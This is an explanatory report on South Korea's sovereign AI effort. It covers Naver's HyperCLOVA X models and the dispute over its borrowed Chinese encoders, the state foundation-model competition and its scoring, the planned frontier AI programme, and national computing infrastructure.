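# South Korea's sovereign AI programme: national foundation models, computing power and law

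## Why South Korea wants its own AI models, and the case of Naver

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, from translation to programming. American and Chinese companies make the leading ones. South Korea is trying to build its own, an aim usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can train, change and run without permission from a foreign company or government. Korean supporters of this aim disagree about how much of such a model must be developed domestically. In January 2026, Naver, the company most closely tied to the idea, lost its place in the national competition because of this disagreement. The competition is a state project that lends processors and data to several teams and drops some of them after each round.

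### From renting a model to training one

What a model learns is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model from scratch, engineers first set the weights to random values. The model then predicts the next token of a text (a word, part of a word or a single character), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. This process is repeated over trillions of tokens.

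*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes how Naver trained a model of roughly 32 billion weights. The first stage used 6 trillion tokens, mostly Korean and English, in passages of up to about 4,000 tokens. Over three further stages, Naver lengthened the passages to 32,000 tokens and cut general text from 79 to 17 percent of the mix, in favour of code, mathematics and worked instructions. It then fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers and used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answering well.

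Most users of AI rent access to a foreign company's model, sending each request to its servers and paying by the token, and they can lose that access overnight. A more independent route is to download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and train it further on Korean text. The Korean startup Upstage did this with its early model SOLAR, which began from the weights of the French company Mistral. Developers who take this route keep a working copy but depend on others for the next generation. Even teams that train their own models usually do so on American processors.

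### The case for a Korean model, and the objections

The risk of losing access to US models has become more credible. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) note that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra faced similar delays. They expect tighter restrictions and think it plausible that Anthropic and OpenAI will eventually stop selling outside access to their most capable models.

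Kan and colleagues give two reasons for South Korea not to rely on open-weight models, even though good ones are free to download. The first is that licences are getting stricter. A business that earns more than $20 million a year from serving models, for example, must negotiate a separate agreement with the Chinese company Moonshot before it can offer Kimi K3. The second is that a lab which publishes its weights today may stop tomorrow. The second reason is stronger, but Korea could still use copies it had already downloaded, so it would always have a fallback as good as the last open release. A home-trained model improves on that fallback only if it is about as good, or if the people who trained it can go on to train a better one. On this view, the state is paying mainly for people who can train models.

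Cost is less of an obstacle to building a decent national model than it used to be. Motif Technologies, a Korean startup with fewer than 30 staff, spent about $15 million on computing for its model Motif 3, including failed experiments but not salaries or data. By Kan and colleagues' comparison, Motif 3 beat the best American open-weight models. It is not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in the world, so its cost does not show that Korea could afford to build one. In August 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), which runs the competition, considered restructuring it because of the gap between Korean and frontier models, according to Money Today (2026).

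Sceptics also doubt that anyone would choose a domestic model, though there are now some counterexamples. In July 2026 the portal Daum began running its AI search summaries on Upstage's model and on chips from the Korean firm FuriosaAI (정, 2026, *다음 AI 요약, 퓨리오사AI NPU로 돌린다*). Naver's own AI search service, AI Tab, has passed 10 million users (이, 2026, *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*). In both cases, however, the portal chose the model for its visitors, so this is decent evidence of quality but weak evidence that businesses or individuals would pay for a Korean model over an American one.

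Control of data is a good reason not to rent a foreign model, since a ministry or an army will hesitate to send its documents to servers abroad. It does not obviously favour training one from scratch, because an open-weight model also runs on an isolated network. Naver has a further argument for doing so. Its *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) notes that a military customer may have to audit whether a model complies with the rules of engagement, and that such an audit requires the exact dataset used to train that version, which nobody can reconstruct from the weights alone.

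Naver's longest-standing argument is about language and culture. In *HyperCLOVA X*, an article on the European Commission's Futurium platform, the company retold a well-known Korean joke in which someone asked ChatGPT about the time King Sejong, a fifteenth-century monarch, threw a MacBook, and it made up a story to fit. Foreign models have improved a great deal since then, so the argument now depends on how far they still fall short on Korean language and culture, and whether fixing that takes a new model or only more Korean training for an existing one. Naver's own measurements bear on both questions.

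### Naver and HyperCLOVA X

Naver is roughly South Korea's Google. It runs a search portal, blogs, discussion groups called cafés and a question-and-answer service, which gave it more than 20 years of Korean writing by its users. In 2021 it announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. HyperCLOVA had 82 billion parameters, also called weights. Naver says on Futurium that it was the third in the world to unveil a large language model.

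HyperCLOVA X followed in 2023, and Naver presented it as both a product and a political project. NAVER (2024) defined AI sovereignty as building AI with local data, infrastructure and workforce, a stricter standard than control over the finished model. In mid-2024 Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, and its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, met Nvidia's Jensen Huang in California. The Korea Herald (2024) reported that Naver hoped to develop similar models for customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and quoted a Naver official as saying that sovereign AI requires heavy investment and expertise. Both companies had a commercial interest in sovereign AI. Naver offers models and cloud services, and Kan and colleagues argue that Nvidia wants governments as customers so that it depends less on a few American buyers.

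The idea also had an advocate in government. Ha Jung-woo, who had led AI innovation at Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that builds the models, joined President Lee Jae-myung's office in June 2025. *Naver's sovereign AI plan questioned over use of China's open-source technology*, published by AJP in January 2026, pictures him at a briefing on the competition as senior presidential secretary for AI future planning. If the connection gave Naver any advantage, it did not prevent the company's elimination from the competition a few days later.

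According to the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), Naver trained the model on data that was one-third Korean, one-third multilingual (mostly English) and one-third computer code. On Futurium, the company says the training data was 6,500 times the size of GPT-3's, but on its product page it says the model learned from 6,500 times as much Korean data as GPT-4. These claims are inconsistent, and OpenAI has never published the composition of GPT-4's data, so the one-third Korean share is the more useful figure.

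The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, had to be adapted to Korean. The standard method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit until its vocabulary is full. This works badly for Korean because a Korean character takes three bytes, where an English letter takes one, and because Korean attaches particles and endings to its nouns and verbs, so the same noun turns up in many forms. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021) describes how the first HyperCLOVA used software to cut each sentence into its smallest meaningful parts before the merging began. *Hakgyo-eseo*, "at school", can then yield two reusable units, "school" and "at".

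With a tokenizer of this kind, HyperCLOVA X needed an average of 676 tokens for a Korean document in Naver's sample, compared with 1,420 for GPT-4 and 2,079 for Meta's LLaMA. Providers charge by the token and a model can hold only a limited number at once, so the same budget and token limit covered about twice as much Korean text as with GPT-4. HyperCLOVA X was less efficient on code, which took about 18 percent more tokens than with GPT-4. Google's Gemma, which has a much larger vocabulary, already needed only 1,018 tokens for the Korean documents, so a foreign company could narrow the gap without making Korean its main concern.

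Naver then compared its larger and smaller models, HCX-L and HCX-S, with others on three Korean and three English test collections. Some of the average scores, out of 100:

| Model | Starting point | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCX-L | Untrained weights | 72.07 | 58.25 |
| HCX-S | Untrained weights | 61.73 | 47.08 |
| EEVE 10.8B | SOLAR, itself begun from Mistral | 60.10 | 54.62 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Untrained weights, mainly English data | 48.92 | 58.33 |

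HCX-L matched LLaMA 2 in English and beat it by 23 points in Korean, which is strong evidence that Korean data matters, although one of the Korean test collections was Naver's own. The results are weaker evidence for training a model from scratch. EEVE, a small model adapted from foreign weights, came within two points of HCX-S in Korean and scored more than seven points higher in English. Specialisation also weakened HyperCLOVA X's general knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of real English search queries, HCX-L scored 24 and LLaMA 2 scored 37.

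NAVER's lead over GPT-4 depended on the test. On HAE-RAE, which covers Korean vocabulary, history and general knowledge, NAVER reported 84.1 for its model and 68.2 for GPT-4. *KMMLU* consists of 35,030 questions from original Korean exams, and several Naver Cloud researchers helped compile it (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025). On its Korea-specific part, NAVER's model scored 55.21 and GPT-4 scored 54.89, practically a tie. NAVER (2024) nevertheless presented the KMMLU results as a demonstration of sovereign AI. It claimed a higher overall average than GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro, but not than GPT-4.

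In 2025 Naver introduced HyperCLOVA X THINK, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and documented it in *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). By then the company had a place in the national competition, and its entries would handle more than text.

### The Qwen encoders and the independence rule

On 29 December 2025 Naver Cloud released the two models it had built for the competition. HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think handles text and images, and SEED 8B Omni can take in and produce text, images and sound. No other team showed a model that worked with both images and sound. At the public presentation the next day, Sung Nakho, who runs large-scale AI technology at Naver Cloud, compared a text-only model to a brain that has read books but never seen the world, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond "Book-Smart LLMs"*.

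To process images or sound, such a model needs an encoder, a separate network that converts them into a form a language model can use. A vision encoder cuts a picture into small squares, 14 pixels a side in Naver's case, and computes lists of numbers that describe their content. A thin connecting layer converts these lists to the format the language model uses for words, so the model processes text and pictures in the same way. An audio encoder computes similar lists for short slices of sound.

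Naver had taken its encoders from Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. In early January 2026, an analysis comparing the vision encoder's weights with Alibaba's circulated among developers. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent. Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as vectors and measures how closely their directions match. Networks that start from different random values would normally score far lower, so there was little doubt about where the weights came from, and Naver did not deny it.

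The science ministry's call for proposals did not clearly say whether a language model trained in South Korea could have a borrowed part attached. It asked for a model developed domestically "from design to pre-training", free of licensing problems with third-party models, and it excluded derivatives, meaning foreign models with some extra training. When the dispute broke out, a ministry official conceded in The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed.

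Naver argued that the language model is the "brain" and the encoder only the "optic nerve". It said it had chosen a standard, well-tested encoder for stability, already had its own vision technology, and could replace the encoder later. Critics answered that an encoder also determines which visual details matter, which is part of the brain's work. The Asia Business Daily cited industry sources who put the encoder at about 12 percent of the 32B model's parameters. That looks high, because the encoder Naver later built as a replacement has about 637 million parameters, or 2 percent of 32 billion, though the Qwen encoder may have been a different size.

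The ministry announced on 15 January that it had disqualified Naver, even though Naver had passed the benchmark tests. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung accepted that the encoders were open source and free of licensing problems. But he said in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* that Naver had not proved it had completely reset the weights and rebuilt them with data it had secured itself. Under the independence rule, a team may borrow a design, but it must start from untrained weights and do the training itself.

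Ryu also gave a slightly different account. In Inven Global's transcript, *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), he described using outside encoders as common practice and said the problem was that Naver used the weights "in a frozen state", with no further training. Naver's papers only partly match this. According to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the audio encoder, which had itself started from OpenAI's speech model Whisper, stayed frozen. But the engineers write that they trained the vision encoder further in both models, on Korean landmarks, cultural objects and printed text. One would expect such training to leave a similarity just short of 100 percent. Further training makes no difference under the stricter wording, because it still starts from Alibaba's weights.

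The two sides still disagree about whether the rules were clear in advance. In The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), the ministry maintains that its guidelines contained relevant wording and examples, that it had explained the concept at information sessions, and that Naver never asked about the encoders beforehand. Naver submitted an explanation after the evaluation had begun, repeating that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed share was small, but the ministry disregarded it. Kan and colleagues side more with Naver. They say the government decided only after the teams had submitted that foreign designs were acceptable and that even auxiliary parts needed training from initialised weights. Naver could still have asked, but the official's admission a week before the verdict supports their account, as does Ryu's promise of more specific standards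 for the next round, with scores graded by how much of the training a team had done itself.

Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports two experts' conflicting views on what the rule is for. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University found the outcome predictable, because a model meant for critical national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University would replace the from-scratch test as the core criterion with whether Korea has the right and the ability to modify and operate the model. Naver probably meets that standard, because it held the weights, could change them and needed nobody's permission to run them. But if the rule is meant to ensure that people in Korea can build every part, the ministry was right to want a demonstration, and in January Naver had offered only assurances.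 Naver's own definition of sovereignty, which includes local data and a local workforce, is closer to the ministry's position than to the defence Naver gave.

### Naver after the competition

Naver accepted the decision and declined to compete for the place the ministry then reopened. It responded on the technical side in June 2026 with HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small model for drones, tactical vehicles and other equipment with little computing power. This time the engineers trained the vision encoder from random weights on about 30 billion image–text samples in Korean and English. To teach it to pick up small print and fine detail, they then attached it to a temporary language model, which they later discarded. They also built an audio encoder using roughly 1,000 hours of speech.

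Naver reports that SEED 4B outscored the 8B Omni model, which is twice its size, on every test in the comparison. This does not show that the new encoders are better than Alibaba's, because SEED 4B also received much more training in reasoning, and Naver attributes the largest gains to that training. A comparison with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, a model of the same size, is more informative. Naver's model scored higher on visual mathematics (66.6 to 62.8) but lower on reading documents (92.9 to 95.0) and on a test of speech in video (42.2 to 46.1). Naver could therefore replace Alibaba's encoders within about six months without much loss of quality, at least in a small model.

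In September 2026, the ministry that had disqualified Naver chose it for another project. A Naver-led group of 32 companies and institutions beat one led by SK Telecom for a contract to develop a sovereign AI model for cybersecurity, and the government will support the work with up to 256 Nvidia processors, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정* (김, 2026) describes a plan to strengthen attack and defence skills separately in models of around 700 billion parameters, based on HyperCLOVA X and on EXAONE, the model of Naver's former competitor LG AI Research.

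Naver is also still working on general-purpose models. In June, *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* (현, 2026) reported that the company was developing a HyperCLOVA X with 500 billion parameters, to compete with Chinese models in the second half of the year by getting more done per token. At the end of October, a company representative said only that Naver was still improving the model and increasing its size. A research group at the parent company works on world models, which generate realistic surroundings that respond to a robot's or a car's movements.

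Naver has also moved closer to Nvidia, which may reopen the old argument. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"*, reported on 9 November that Naver Cloud had joined the coalition behind Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. Members share training data, tasks and practice environments for reinforcement learning, and Naver is using Nemotron's training methods and datasets, together with Korean data, to develop HyperCLOVA X. There is no sign in the announcement that Naver will start from Nvidia's weights, so it would still meet the central condition of the independence rule. Using shared datasets makes it harder to meet Ryu's demand that teams secure their own data, although the state itself supplied shared data to the competitors. Naver no longer has to meet that demand because it has left the competition.

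## The national competition to build a foundation model, and the larger programme planned after it

The science ministry launched the competition, formally the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, in June 2025. It chose to hold a tournament rather than fund a single company. The ministry wanted a Korean model that would perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

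### The rules and the first round

According to Kan and colleagues, fifteen consortia applied and ten passed a document review. In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, NC AI (part of the games company NCSoft) and Upstage. The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained at the end of 2026, and then to support those two through 2027.

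The state helps the teams with computing, data and staff. For the first round it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the processors used to train most large models, from SK Telecom and Naver, and lent them to the other three contestants. It spent about $45 million on data. Most of this went to Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use, and each team also received about $2 million to buy data of its own. The ministry offered each team about $1.4 million more to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million, which is tiny by the standards of American AI companies.

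At the end of each round, each team receives a score out of 100. Benchmarks (standardised tests of a model's abilities) count for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25.

LG AI Research won the first round in January 2026, with 33.6 of the 40 benchmark points. The ministry eliminated NC AI, which came last, as planned, but also disqualified Naver over its borrowed encoders. This left the competition a team short, so the ministry reopened one place. In February the place went to Motif Technologies, which had split off from the software company Moreh only a year earlier. Motif had raised $17 million, and the first model it trained itself, in June 2025, had 2.6 billion parameters. Lee (2026) recalls in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that changing the rules midway drew criticism at the time.

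### The second round

All four teams released the weights of their new models in July 2026. The ministry had asked the testing company Artificial Analysis to evaluate them on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. According to 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, make up 34 percent of the index, coding and scientific reasoning 24 percent each, and general abilities 18 percent. The entire index is in English.

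| Team | Model | Index score | Ministry's total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 |

Kan and colleagues note that the two startups beat the two conglomerates on the index with models less than half the size. By the ministry's count, Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. The ministry nevertheless eliminated Motif on 18 August and sent the other three teams through to the third round. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Vice Minister Ryu praised Motif's technology but said it had done worse than the others on usability and applicability.

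The ministry published the detailed results in stages. At first it gave only the averages and the gaps between the best and worst teams. Two days later it added the top score in each category. It released every team's total on the evening of 27 August, after Motif objected. The figures below come from 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, and from 이.

| Category | Maximum | Motif | Average of four teams | Best team |
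|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 | 9.5 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Korean state benchmark | 15 | 12.7 | 13.1 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 28.8 | LG, 29.5 |
| Specialist users | 15 | 8.4 | 10.5 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| General public | 10 | 5.7 | 7.0 | LG, 7.6 |

The state benchmark, run by the National Information Society Agency, covers mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. Ten outside experts, half of them academics, judged each team's strategy and technology, its results and plans, and its likely contribution to the wider economy. The specialist users were 49 heads of AI startups. The organisers drew the 185 members of the public panel at random within quotas for age and sex.

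Motif was last in every category except the index. Upstage came first in none of the five but finished second overall, so the scoring favoured teams without a weak category.

The users did more than the experts to eliminate Motif, because a category's effect on the ranking depends on how far apart its scores are, and only indirectly on its maximum. The experts could award up to 35 points, but their highest and lowest marks were just 2.4 points apart. The users could award up to 25, and they put Motif 5 points behind the top team. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, which took the last available place in the next round. Average marks from the users would have raised Motif's total to about 69.3, enough to stay in. Average marks from the experts would have raised it only to about 67.5, which was not enough.

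### Was the scoring fair?

Motif's most specific complaint was about the conversion of its index score, which shrank its lead over LG from 16 index points to about 4 points in the ministry's total. The ministry probably just rescaled a 100-point index to 25 points. 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, gives Motif's unrounded index score as 47.4, and a quarter of that is 11.85. 이 defends the conversion as a sensible correction, because it is unclear what a given gap on the index means in practice, but the ministry does not seem to have corrected anything. For Motif to overtake LG with all other marks unchanged, each index point would have had to count for about 0.45 points instead of 0.25, so a modest change to the formula would not have been enough.

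The user tests are more open to criticism. Kan and colleagues object that outsiders don't know which tasks the users tried or what they were told to look for, and that the tests were not blind, so people may have favoured famous companies. This bias is more plausible for the public panel than for the 49 people who run AI companies, but both groups ranked Motif last.

Another possible explanation is that users judged the whole service, not just the model. An executive at a Korean data company points out in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) that usability also depends on the interface and the tools around a model. A company as small as Motif would probably have less time to polish these.

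The expert reviews are hard to assess because the ministry has published only total marks. Kan and colleagues suspect that criteria such as "ecosystem impact" favour large companies. They also heard that some reviewers feared foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad. That objection would be odd, because the competition requires teams to publish their work. 이, who mostly sides with the ministry, agrees that ten written opinions are a weak basis for 35 points and would rather measure how often a model completes set tasks.

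The ministry replied that the project is meant to produce models that are usable as well as strong, and that it had agreed the criteria with the teams and announced them publicly. It had also raised the weight of usability in the expert review from 10 points to 15 after the first round.

*이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) reports that Motif's rivals accuse it of tuning its model to the benchmarks. The American data company AfterQuery had announced that it was Motif 3's only data partner, and one rival challenged Motif to publish its scores from before and after the collaboration. Motif answered that the work was meant to improve the model as an agent, not just its scores. 이 adds that Motif had bought datasets related to the index, but that nobody has established any cheating.

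Motif first accepted its elimination but objected nine days later. It said it wanted the detailed scores and the reasons behind them, but did not want its place back and would not enter the third round. On 10 September the agency handling the objection dismissed it. The decision gave no reasons, according to *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* (김, 2026), though the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately.

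The ministry's heavy weighting of usability makes sense if the competition aims to produce a model that offices and factories can adopt soon. It is harder to justify if the aim is to come within 5 percent of the world's best models, because the ministry dropped the team that was closest.

### How far away the 95 percent target is

Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an index score of 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, November 2026), which would put the target at about 62. Motif 3 reached 72 percent of Fable 5.2's score, Solar Open2 57 percent, A.X K2 54 percent and K-EXAONE 2.0 48 percent. The Korean scores are from version 4.1.1 of the index, so the percentages are only approximate if Artificial Analysis used a different version in November. The Korean models are also from July and Fable 5.2 is from November, and the three remaining teams are still working on their next entries.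 Even so, Upstage would have to gain about 25 points to reach the target, and the leading models will probably keep improving.

Ryu said in August that the gap to the world's top models had narrowed since the first round. But Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, who came to the job from LG AI Research, asked publicly that month whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changes every few months. By late September there were reports that the ministry might cancel the final round.

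### The frontier programme

On 2 October Ryu announced that the competition would continue and that the state would start a separate programme in 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, roughly ten times the competition's budget. Most of the money would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. The three teams remaining in the competition's third round receive about 1,000 of the older B200 GPUs.

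The state would take an equity stake in whatever company builds the model, whereas in the competition it simply gives support. The public could share in the returns if the company makes money. Participating companies must match the state's investment with private money. The ministry has not decided whether to create a special purpose company, a firm that exists only for this project.

Ryu explained the change of approach in 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. The ministry had asked companies and experts whether handing out more GPUs under the existing format would close the gap with frontier models. They agreed that the country should concentrate its resources instead. Ryu thinks it is unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but that about 5 trillion won from the state, plus matching private money, could produce a model close to China's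 best open ones. This is arguably a more modest aim than the original 95 percent, and it would cost much more.

Reports put the programme's cost at either 4.6 or 4.7 trillion won, a difference that is probably due to rounding. The budget proposal sets aside 3.85 trillion won for GPUs and 0.8 trillion for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data, a total of 4.65 trillion, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. A lawmaker was already using the lower figure on 6 October, before the budget passed, so it isn't evidence that parliament cut the programme. Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to 박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. The ministry's AI spending stayed at the proposed 9.4 trillion won, so a large cut to the programme, its biggest item, is unlikely.

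### Objections in parliament

Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, pressed Bae on the programme twice in October. Park counted 5 trillion won of state money and 11 trillion of private investment, and warned that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could give a monopoly to a favoured few. He also asked whether the government would pressure businesses to contribute. Ryu had spoken of a matching investment, which would suggest about 5 trillion won of private money, less than half of Park's figure. The ministry has not yet settled the terms.

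Bae answered, in 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, that worries about favouritism had shaped the plan. The ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the competition's two finalists. That would have meant more than 10,000 GPUs for companies that had expected about 1,000 each, so it switched to an open call and to equity. An open call makes the choice of company easier to defend, but Park's concern remains because one group may still end up with most of the money.

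Park also asked who had decided on the programme. Bae said that he had proposed it himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the finance authorities, and that the president had not ordered it. He admitted that some of the meetings had no minutes. He said that lawmakers could inspect the draft budget, but that the finance authorities opposed handing it over.

### Whether South Korea needs both

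Seong-yeop Lee, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the competition still has a purpose. He argues in Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model and ignore the others. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the competition was also meant to produce a frontier model. He wants the government to define the competition's new goal and avoid paying twice for the same datasets. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the competition began, and that South Korea lacked a strategy.

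Bae replies that the two projects serve different needs. Many industries want a model that is cheap, fast, secure and specialised, and do not need a huge one. The frontier model is for problems that smaller models cannot solve, including cybersecurity threats. This division is reasonable, since a frontier model would be too expensive for routine factory tasks such as sorting invoices. But the state may not need to train the smaller models from scratch in a separate competition, because developers could in principle derive them from the frontier model once it exists. The best argument for keeping the competition may be that the frontier programme could fail or run late.

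The competition's models will also need customers. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that people from industry and universities are urging the state to create early demand by buying Korean AI. The 2027 budget proposal would create some of that demand, with 250 billion won for a chatbot and agents that run on Korean models and are open to the whole population. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will run the service, which the ministry expects to handle about 10 million users a day.

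The ministry plans to choose the two finalists in February 2027. They can then join the frontier programme or keep adapting their own models for particular industries. Ryu is considering giving them some advantage in the frontier selection, which will also be open to companies that never competed. 이 (2026) reported in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* that the ministry would invite applications as soon as the budget passed and pick the recipients around the same time as the finalists. No call for applications seems to have followed in the first days after the vote. The schedule is tight because the programme is due to start in March and the state-owned Korea Development Bank must first review the investment, which Ryu expects to take considerable time.

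## Computing power and memory chips: what South Korea must buy and what it sells

Korean developers train their models on Nvidia's GPUs, and the frontier programme would buy 10,000 more. The independence rule covers weights and training but not hardware, so a team can win the national competition with a model that depended on an American supplier for its training. Nvidia in turn depends on South Korea, because SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics, both Korean, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor.

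### Domestic AI chips

South Korea's best-known designers of AI chips are Rebellions and FuriosaAI. They make neural processing units (NPUs), chips built only for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Kan and colleagues judge that both companies trail Nvidia and its American rival AMD in number of chips in service, software maturity and ease of purchase. Google and Amazon also design alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs, but a country that switched to those would still have an American supplier.

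The gap matters more for training a model than for running one. A few chips can run a finished model of moderate size, but training uses thousands. Each chip processes different text and works out how the weights should change, and all of them must pool their results before any can take the next step. One faulty chip or software bug can hold up the whole group, and Nvidia has spent almost two decades on the software and connections that prevent this.

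Some public projects already divide the work this way. Busan Metropolitan City (2026) describes a small data centre for the shipbuilding industry in which 32 Nvidia GPUs will handle training and 168 Korean NPUs will run the finished models. Daum also uses FuriosaAI's chips to run the model behind its search summaries. Domestic chips could therefore keep Korean services running if new GPUs stopped arriving, but they are not yet a realistic way to train the next large model.

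### The national AI computing centre

In February 2025 South Korea's computing resources fell far short of what advanced models need, according to 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a plan that the science ministry submitted to the National AI Committee. In April the government followed up with a three-stage plan to rent about 3,800 GPUs immediately, buy 10,000 within the year for 1.46 trillion won, and open a national AI computing centre by 2027. Up to half of the centre's AI chips were to be Korean by 2030.

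The state wanted to build the centre through a joint company with private partners. The first tender closed without a bidder on 30 May 2025, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Project Fails to Attract Bidders in First Tender*. The ministry repeated the tender on the same terms, and two weeks later it again closed without a bidder.

The terms were poor for investors. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* reports that the state would have owned 51 percent of the company while investing at most 200 billion won in a project that could cost 2.5 trillion. The private partners would have supplied the rest and, if the company closed, would have had to buy back the state's shares with interest. They would have carried nearly all the risk without controlling the business, which few people expected to make much money.

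In September the ministry reopened bidding on very different terms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*. It cut the public stake to less than 30 percent and dropped the buyback clause. It offered up to 2.5 trillion won in loans from a state bank, raised the tax credit for such investments from 1–10 percent to 15–25 percent, and let the operator choose its own services and prices. It also promised to send public AI projects to the centre first, so the operator would have some customers from the start.

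The ministry also abolished the 50 percent target for Korean chips and asked bidders to propose their own ways of promoting them. This was probably unavoidable, because customers who want to train models need GPUs. But it removed the only part of the plan that would have made the centre less dependent on Nvidia. Korean chips now get a separate zone where designers can test prototypes, and the operator may put proven chips into commercial service.

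Even the improved terms attracted only one bidder, a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company (Yoo (2025), in *South Korea $1.4bn AI compute project set to make progress*). Its members include Naver Cloud, Kakao, the telecoms company KT and Samsung Electronics. In June 2026 the consortium, the government and a state investment fund set up the joint company, which broke ground on 3 August at Solaseado, a development in Haenam county in the far south-west. The ministry says the centre will be completed in 2028 (서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*), a year later than originally planned. In 2027, researchers and companies are to get some computing time at Samsung SDS's existing data centres.

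The centre will cost 2.4 trillion won and should hold 15,000 GPUs in 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, according to 한 (2026), in *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 'AI 수도' 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*. It will start with 40 megawatts of power and later have 80. That is ample for the 2028 target but probably too little for the 2030 one, because 80 megawatts shared among 50,000 GPUs is 1.6 kilowatts each. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can draw about 14 kilowatts, or nearly 1.8 per GPU, excluding cooling, and newer models need more. To reach 50,000, the operator would have to find more electricity, or the ministry would have to count one new GPU as several old ones. There is some room for that, since Money Today's *"B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible"... National AI Computing Center adapts* (2026) describes both the model and the number of GPUs as open to change.

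### Nvidia's pledges and the private data centres

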